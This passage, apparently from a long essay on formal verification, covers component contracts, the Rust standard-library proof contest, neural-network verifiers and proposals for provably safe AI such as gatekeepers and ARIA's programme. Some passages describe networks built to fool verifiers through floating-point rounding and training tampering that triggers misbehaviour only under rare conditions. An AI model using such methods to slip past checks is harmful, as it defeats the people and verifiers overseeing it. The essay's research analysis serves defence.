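On wet grass, though, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 2 metres per second every second. The vehicle then needs 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle. Both programs are still correct, because the brake controller's guarantee doesn't cover a surface like that. The Red Team's attack on the HACMS ground vehicle exploited a similar gap, the designers' poor model of how fast the vehicle could slow down. KRACK was the same kind of failure in a protocol, because the encryption relied on a property of nonces that the handshake didn't ensure.

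Contracts can also be circular, with each component relying on the other. Circular reasoning of this kind is sound if each guarantee depends only on what the other component has done so far, because the proof can then use induction over steps. It fails for guarantees about what will eventually happen. If A guarantees that it will eventually reply provided that B does, and B guarantees that it will eventually reply provided that A does, both can satisfy their contracts without ever replying.

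Cofer and colleagues used a tool called AGREE to check contracts automatically. For example, they checked the rules that determine which ground station may give the helicopter which commands. When the contracts don't imply the desired property, AGREE produces a scenario in which the property fails. Separate evidence is needed that the smallest components meet their contracts, and that evidence may be only testing.

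So a large proof can consist of small ones, plus a proof that the contracts fit together. De Millo and colleagues wrongly ruled this out, but they were right that it doesn't happen by itself. Somebody has to divide the system and find contracts that are true but still strong enough to be useful. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the benefits shrink when security depends on many trusted components, or on large ones.

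### Concurrency and old code

Concurrency makes it harder to verify components separately. Two threads that take 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and with 20 steps each there are about 138 billion. Fisher and colleagues suggest avoiding concurrency where possible, since many critical systems can run one thread at a time.

The alternative is to extend contracts to threads. In concurrent separation logic, which the xv6 proof uses, each piece of memory belongs either to one thread or to a lock that threads must take turns holding. A proof about one thread then doesn't have to cover what the other threads do, except when that thread takes a lock. This doesn't work as neatly for code that shares data without locks.

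Fisher and colleagues also advised against verifying existing code, because the verifiers have to work out what its programmers intended and can't change the design to suit the proof. AI provers have weakened this advice, since their proofs about xv6 and the 123 libraries all dealt with existing code. But nobody has verified anything as large as Linux.

HACMS dealt with old code by containing it. Boeing's engineers first moved the helicopter's existing mission software into a virtual machine on seL4, a step that added no security by itself. They then split the software between several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and finally rewrote the most critical parts as small separate components. The engineers, who were not verification experts, did most of this work.

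### The Rust standard library

Sometimes the shared core is a library. The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects most code that could cause memory errors, but programmers can mark some code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. The standard library, which almost every Rust program uses, has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 that contain unsafe code. A mistake in one of them could cause memory errors even in programs that have no unsafe code of their own.

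In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon started a contest to verify the Rust standard library, with cash rewards for completing specific challenges. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results up to March 2026. Contributors wrote 725 proof set-ups by hand for Kani, the main tool, and over 50 proofs with another tool. But by October 2025 progress had levelled off, with most of the library untouched.

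Amazon's researchers then automated the set-ups. Their program calls a function with inputs that stand for every possible value, and Kani checks whether any of them causes one of several memory errors or related faults. Kani follows loops up to a fixed number of passes and reports a failure if a loop could go further. The results for the library's 33,955 functions were:

| Outcome | Functions |
|---|---|
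| Verified automatically | 11,970 |
| Attempted without success | 4,778 |
| Skipped | 17,207 |

Kani verified about 35% of the functions automatically, but most of these were easy. Only 806 were unsafe, and 622 of those had no contract. Cook and colleagues treat these 622 as candidates for further review, since some may have passed only because Kani doesn't check for the relevant fault. Counting the manual work, 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have proofs based on contracts.

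Whether these proofs can be combined depends on what each function assumes. If a function is safe for every input, it is safe wherever a program calls it. Other functions are safe only if the caller meets some condition, such as passing a position inside the buffer. Kani can check that callers meet this condition if it is part of a formal contract, but not if it appears only in a comment.

Kani also doesn't check that functions preserve rules such as a list's recorded length never exceeding the memory reserved for it. One function could set the length too high without causing a fault itself, and another could then use that length and read past the end of the reserved memory, even though each function passed its own check.

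The largest group of skipped functions is the 9,635 generic ones, which work for many types of data. The automatic method can't generate inputs for them until someone chooses a type. Some of the 4,778 unsuccessful attempts failed because the function depends on special processor operations that Kani doesn't model. The two challenges about concurrency had no accepted solutions.

The contest has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, although it has exposed some wrong results and misleading documentation. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) takes this as a sign that the library's existing tests are good. That is plausible for the functions Kani can handle, but the generic and concurrent code is still mostly unverified.

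### Keeping proofs up to date

When verified code changes, people rerun the old proof, as Microsoft does for SymCrypt, and repair the steps that fail. Lemmas that don't depend on the changed code usually still work, though De Millo and colleagues doubted that a proof would carry over even to a program that differed by one line. Potts and colleagues count this reuse as an advantage over conventional certification, which requires an expensive review after every change.

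seL4 has the longest record. In a message to the project's mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015), one of the leaders of the proof, wrote that the team had been updating it continually since 2009. This was significant work, but they thought they could keep it up. The verified code also gave them fewer reasons to make changes, because it didn't need the usual stream of bug fixes.

It was hard to predict how much work a repair would take, and Klein called this "a bit of a black art". Changing something central could invalidate much of the proof, so the team tried to choose changes that fit the existing design. The team kept some experimental features on a separate branch until they were ready for verification, and anyone who wanted a verified feature outside the team's plans had to pay for it. The proof stayed current partly because the kernel changed slowly.

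Faster-moving projects rely more on automation. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes proofs about a new part of Signal's code that run automatically whenever someone changes that code. Signal's engineers can maintain the proofs, but the proofs cover only the core of the new code. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary developers maintain proofs in this way, according to slides by Collins Aerospace (2024).

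The Rust contest also reruns its proofs on every proposed change, but only for changes to its own copy of the library. A new version of Rust comes out every six weeks, and the contest's figures from March 2026 are for a version from October 2025. A user with the latest release would have to check which verified functions had changed since then.

### Misuse of legitimate permissions

Isolation doesn't help if an attacker can do harm with permissions that a component is supposed to have. A mail program needs to read and send messages. If an attacker gets it to forward private messages to a stranger, every step is within its permissions, so the kernel won't block them. The same would be true of an AI system behind a verified barrier if its job required similar permissions.

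In HACMS, Cofer and colleagues excluded the most obvious case by assuming that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They assumed this because the designers of a military vehicle can't decide in advance what its operators will need to do. If an attacker steals an authorised user's identity, they write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

An attacker who controls the camera can't reach the rest of the helicopter's software, but can send false data through the permitted channel. Protection against this depends on how well the mission software checks the data it receives, and false data that looks plausible might get through.

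Designers can reduce the damage by giving components fewer permissions or by adding a small verified monitor that overrides dangerous actions. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers added geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a set area even if other software tries to fly it out. They proved the helicopter's version functionally correct. Such a monitor still depends on its specification. Draper Laboratory found a geofencing violation on one of the aircraft and attributes it to a specification that didn't match what people intuitively wanted.

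## Proofs about trained neural networks

A verified barrier can limit what an AI system can access, but what the system does with its permissions depends on a trained neural network. Most proofs about such networks concern small networks and narrow properties, such as whether a network gives an image the same label when its pixels change slightly.

### Code and weights

A neural network is a long formula containing many numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers write the code that evaluates the formula, but a training program sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's outputs on a large set of examples.

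The code that runs a neural network is ordinary software, so the methods of the earlier sections apply to it. One example is llama.cpp, the model-running program whose size check could wrap around to zero. Someone could prove that it is memory-safe, or that it multiplies and adds the right numbers in the right order. Either proof would hold for any weights. If someone replaced a helpful model's weights with ones trained to give dangerous advice, the code would still meet its specification, which only requires it to evaluate the formula.

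The same program can run a network with 13,000 weights or one with 138 million, so the length of the code is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about the network's behaviour. The proof costs for seL4 and xv6 were measured per line of code, and they can't be used to predict whether proofs about weights would cost more or less.

### Local robustness

Most proofs about networks concern local robustness. Take an input x₀, such as a photograph that a network labels "cat", and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if every input close to x₀ gets the same label:

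> For every input x, if each value in x differs from the matching value in x₀ by at most ε, then x gets the same label as x₀.

Networks often lack this property, and a change too small for a person to notice can switch a network's label from "cat" to something else. Testing can't establish that a network has the property, because there are too many altered pictures to try. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

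Local robustness is popular partly because it is easy to specify. It only requires the label to stay the same when the input changes slightly, so nobody has to define what a cat is. This also makes it weak, since a network that consistently labels a cat as a dog satisfies it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from a simple unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

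> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, works out a range for each step:

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU therefore outputs something between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose. The true maximum is 1, because whenever one unit is positive the other is 0. Interval bounds lose that connection by recording each unit's range separately.

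Splitting on the sign of x restores it. If x is at least 0, then y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each of n inputs has its own pair of units, and y is the total, which never exceeds n. A case that fixes the signs of k inputs has an interval bound of k + 2(n − k), or 2n − k. This equals n only when k = n, so proving that y never exceeds n requires every case to fix every sign. That makes 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 inputs.

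Better bounds can avoid the explosion. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1, which proves the result without any splitting. The same method bounds the sum of n pairs by n, also without splitting. It works because both bounds are written in terms of x, so the x terms cancel when the bounds are added.

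Straight-line bounds aren't always exact either. Over the same range, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) has a maximum of 0.5, but the best upper bound from straight lines is 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 gives the exact maximum.

No known verification method is fast for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast general way of finding one would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

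One of those problems is whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and a network can encode it. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 forces x to be either 0 (false) or 1 (true). Other units can then test the parts of the formula. For example, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if "a or b or not c" is false, and 0 otherwise. The formula can be true exactly when all these expressions can be 0 at once.

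This is a milder obstacle than undecidability, since a fixed network always finishes and a verifier could in principle check every case. The result also concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show how hard typical networks are to verify.

### How current verifiers work

Before 2017, specialised tools could verify networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues then used a program called Reluplex to verify properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which researchers had built as a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take the positions and speeds of two aircraft as input and output advice about turning. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Reluplex considers the positive and negative cases of a ReLU's input separately only when necessary,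 and many ReLUs never require it.

Most of the best verifiers now use branch and bound. They first compute straight-line bounds for the whole network. If these bounds don't settle the question, the verifiers split it into two cases, for example by fixing the sign of one unit, and compute new bounds for each. They continue until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

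Memory limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. They tried two ways of dividing the work between two processors. One halved peak memory but replaced some straight-line bounds with interval bounds. The resulting error was below 6 in four-layer networks but nearly 800 in a six-layer one, so small losses grow quickly with depth. The other left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by only 34 to 39%.

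### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, gives the best picture of what these tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results for some of the 24 sets of questions:

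| Networks | Weights | Questions | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
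| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The number of weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it, partly because some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change. The questions about the transformers allow every value to change by one brightness step in 255, and the transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

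The 94% depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the figure is 91%. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 sets, but it removed the easiest questions from several of them, so typical images may be easier than these results suggest. The main track in 2025 had only 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), so the totals for the two years aren't comparable.

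Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one image classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2 steps in 255, was 83.5% accurate and was proved robust for 66.0% of the test images. The same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps was 57.2% accurate and was proved robust for 35.5% of the images.

### Trusting the verdict

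An AI prover's mistakes do no harm when a small proof checker checks its proofs. Network verifiers usually return a result without a proof that such a checker could check, so the whole verifier is part of the trusted base. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

For now, false claims are caught mainly when tools disagree. If one tool reports that a property holds and another produces a valid counterexample, the first tool loses points. When no tool finds a counterexample, a false claim can go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have found a better method, but the lower figure is safer to rely on because ACT gave 10 incorrect answers on other networks and the transformer questions exclude nearly all cases with known counterexamples.

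The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier built with Claude Code in two months. It settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results. This is good evidence that it works, but it comes from testing rather than from a proof that the verifier is correct.

Even a sound verifier's proof can fail to hold for a network as it runs on a computer, because most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network's output can depend on which processor runs it.

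As with the buffer program, the problem is that the model used in the proof leaves out how the machine handles numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently depending on it. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that proofs about the deployed arithmetic take considerably more computing.

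They designed those networks to mislead verifiers. An ordinary network whose outputs are far from the decision boundary is much less likely to be affected. The attack matters most when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat.

Rounding also causes problems for the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both results could be valid under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly and ran each one in a fixed software environment. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result couldn't count against another tool's proof.

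### Transformers and language models

Most modern language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, calculates how much each word should draw on the others by multiplying pairs of numbers. Both numbers depend on the input, so the graph of their product is a curved surface. In a plain ReLU network, one of the two numbers is a fixed weight, so the product changes in proportion to the other.

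*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses ReLUs to tighten the bounds on products of two variables. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most the smaller of the two. That bound bends where q = k, and verifiers need linear bounds to stay fast. But the smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), so Liu and colleagues could apply existing methods for ReLUs. This gave tighter bounds on most of 1,400 tasks, though the ten models were small and only classified text as positive or negative. The paper describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

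Some researchers have begun to prove properties of parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers attention in the model's first two layers. When the inputs could vary by 0.001, the paper's method certified 47.9% of 480 queries about the second layer, compared with 0.2% for standard straight-line bounds.

Researchers who want to understand a layer of a neural network often train a simpler network to imitate it, because the simpler network's active units, called features, are easier to label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far the imitation can differ from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining one imitation to make it easier to verify reduced its limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proven to survive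 the replacements.

Verifiers can't yet handle all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff treated each layer separately and estimated the range of its inputs from example sentences. Their proofs therefore don't combine into a theorem about the whole model. A proof that calculated the ranges through all the earlier layers would be much harder. In many cases it would also be impossible, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

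### How far this is from "does no harm"

The properties checked for the two sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are closer to safety properties than those for most of the other networks. One classifier has to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The property is that the network gives the right label to every point in a box containing the lists for a sentence and some of its paraphrases.

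α,β-CROWN found a wrongly labelled point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. But a proof also leaves gaps, since a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. And if the classifier does recognise the question, the chatbot could still lie in its answer.

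Closeness is also a worse guide to meaning in text than in pictures. "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" differ by one word but should get different responses from a medical chatbot. Two requests for the same dangerous instructions may share no words. A language model should therefore change its answer after some small edits and keep it after some large ones, and local robustness captures neither requirement.

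The ACAS Xu properties were more useful because the networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could describe a dangerous situation as ranges of those numbers. Nobody has a comparable description of harmful text. A proof that a system does no harm would therefore need a specification that doesn't exist, as well as verifiers that can handle far larger networks.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

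Bound propagation uses only a network's formula and weights. If researchers also understood how the network solves its task, they might be able to skip most of the computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that understanding by reverse engineering the weights.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a minimum accuracy for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The proofs were meant to cover all 64⁴ possible sequences (about 17 million), not just those near one example.

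Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on a particular network, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. Because the calculation is by far the longer part, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

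The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that these networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copy the number they attend to. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The shorter proof therefore checks only sequences made from the largest number, the last number (where the network gives its answer) and at most one other.

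Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about the rest:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

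The second proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third needs only 16 times fewer than the second but loses another 25 points.

The losses have the same cause as the loose bound in the two-unit network. Suppose two parts of a network contribute y and −y, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 0, but minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −1, so the bound is −1. One trick Gross and colleagues used was to move the average of one part into the other before minimizing, which lets such terms cancel. Without it, the third proof in the table would guarantee only 34.9%.

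A better explanation of the network also gave a better bound. Several proofs assume that attention depends only on how large a number is, and they gave tighter bounds for networks where this assumption was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of networks, since a good explanation should lead to a tight bound from a short proof.

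The main obstacle is small errors that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices that the network multiplies together. Each approximation was close, and so was their product. But a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting bound was near zero. A large language model has many more layers in which this can happen. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff published their single-layer results, which they believed were the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability in large language models.

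### Heuristic arguments

Errors in a real network may mostly cancel instead of adding up. Suppose 10,000 small errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 100, but if they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum will typically be around 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can rule it out.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed heuristic arguments as an alternative, which give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu based the idea on a "presumption of independence". They assume that the average of the product of two quantities equals the product of their averages unless there is evidence that the quantities are related.

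In the two-unit network, if x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each average 1/4. A heuristic argument that presumes they are independent gives an average of 1/16 for their product. But the product is always 0, because the two units are never positive together. Once someone points this out, the estimate changes to 0. A heuristic argument stays open to revisions like this, which a valid proof never needs.

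Christiano and colleagues did not solve the central problem of finding a general procedure that accepts good heuristic arguments and rejects misleading ones, as a proof checker does for proofs. Gross and colleagues mention heuristic guarantees only as a possible way for future work to avoid compounding errors.

An attacker who tampers with a network's training could make it misbehave only when several rare conditions occur together. An estimate of the risk that assumes these conditions are independent might be close to zero, even if the attacker can create them at will.

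## Whether AI systems can be proved safe

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model's weights make it harmless, so the main proposals for provably safe AI would either replace the network with ordinary code or check its actions before they take effect.

### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the most ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The paper starts from the fact that even a superintelligent machine can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are easy to check, and one checker the paper cites has only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore run a program written by an untrusted AI system, as long as it came with a proof of its safety.

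Their plan has three main parts:

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s.
- Provably compliant hardware would refuse to run any program that lacked such a proof.
- Provable contracts would be rules that secure hardware checks before a device, such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser, does anything.

Suppose terrorists ask an AI system to design a deadly virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each be unable to act without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful AI systems in use would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would still be used to discover new algorithms, but AI tools would then turn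 these into ordinary code with proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is a different result from his incompleteness theorems. It implies that if a statement can't be proved from a set of axioms, then the axioms hold in some mathematical structure where the statement is false. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a system for which no proof of safety exists must have a flaw, and a clever enough attacker may find it.

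If a fully described finite machine is safe, it can in principle be proved safe. But the proof could be far too long for anyone to write down, so a system may be safe without anyone ever finding a proof. A proof would also cover only the mathematical description of the system, and most critics doubt that anyone could write an adequate description.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A year later Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three components:

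- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the roads, the weather and how other drivers might behave, and the specification might forbid collisions. Engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define what it means for the car's camera software to recognise every pedestrian correctly. A specification for the whole system can therefore be easier to write than one for its parts.

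The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output instead of the network that produced it. The guarantee can also be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read, and they count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 9 includes proofs that the probability of failure is below some limit.

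Because the world model may be wrong, they would also monitor the system as it runs and switch to a simple backup if the model's predictions failed. The backup may have to do more than turn the system off. On a motorway, for example, it would have to bring a self-driving car to a safe stop.

Both proposals call for theorems about viruses, cars and people, which goes well beyond most of the proofs in the earlier sections, since those cover what happens inside a computer.

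### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", which would let a powerful AI system run something like an energy network only with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

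ARIA has since changed the plan a great deal. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million machine-learning project just before it was due to choose a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the next round of physical applications. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says in its mid-2026 version that the original plan relied on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, and that events had ruled this out. ARIA let existing projects finish, including one on drug supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals.

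Nora Ammann, the new director, published a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write models and proofs, first for cybersecurity. By December, the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with another team attacking the results. The programme ends in late 2027.

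ARIA's programme set out to safeguard powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, but it now mainly funds tools and proofs about ordinary software. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to a failed attempt at a proof, so the change is only weak evidence against the original idea.

### Complete rules for the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that neither proposal will soon give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Omohundro and others replied at length in the essay's comments.

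Dickson first objects that proofs are about symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. NASA engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool didn't cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

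Omohundro answered that physicists do have complete rules for everyday conditions, since known particle physics and general relativity predict the result of every experiment except in extreme conditions, such as near black holes. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can calculate most everyday events from those rules. For example, someone who knew only the fundamental theory couldn't work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

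Omohundro's better reply was that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from rest and v its speed, its energy E stays the same:

> ½mv² + ½kx² = E

The first term can't be negative, so x² can't exceed 2E/k. With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 0.2 metres from rest, however long it swings. This limit works like the invariants in the earlier proofs about loops. It still holds with friction, which only removes energy. It can fail if somebody pushes the weight, so even this proof has to assume something about what outsiders can do.

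Ammann's plan includes using AI to find similar quantities for systems too complicated for people to analyze, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. A small checker would then confirm that each one works. This is a good answer to Dickson for machines that engineers can describe with equations. But nobody knows of a quantity that limits the harm a virus or a chatbot's answer can do.

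### Harmful DNA

Dickson's second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes the same criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that Tegmark and Omohundro are asking for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

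Omohundro replied that a DNA synthesiser needs only a much simpler rule. A government body would approve safe sequences and sign each one with a secret cryptographic key, and the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. Proving that the machine follows this rule does not require any knowledge of biology.

This would be useful, but the proof covers only signatures. The people who approve the sequences still have to judge which ones are dangerous, and they may be wrong. A customer might also order two harmless fragments and join them into a dangerous one.

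Dickson's objection is fair against the strongest claims in the papers by Dalrymple and colleagues and by Tegmark and Omohundro, but it doesn't affect the narrower ones. One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose synthesisers that can't make *certain* pathogens. They do, but they also describe an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would likewise block designs unless they were "provably safe for humans".

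### Starting conditions and probabilities

Even perfect rules would be useless unless we knew the starting state of the world they apply to. Dickson gives the example of the human brain. By 2024 researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of one, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest estimating starting conditions from data and allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

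A proof often needs much less data, because it can cover every starting condition in a range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour this way. The world model would list everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case. For a car, the model might let a pedestrian step out at any moment but never move faster than 12 metres per second. The method works less well for a chatbot, because somebody could misuse almost any information.

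Defenders of guaranteed safe AI also point out that it doesn't require certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ:

| Steps | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
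| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | close to 0% | 36.8% |

A world model that is nearly always right can therefore support a good guarantee for a short task but almost none for a long one. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then checking it again.

Limits of this kind are useful against accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this using imperfect models, without proving that the bridges were certain to be safe.

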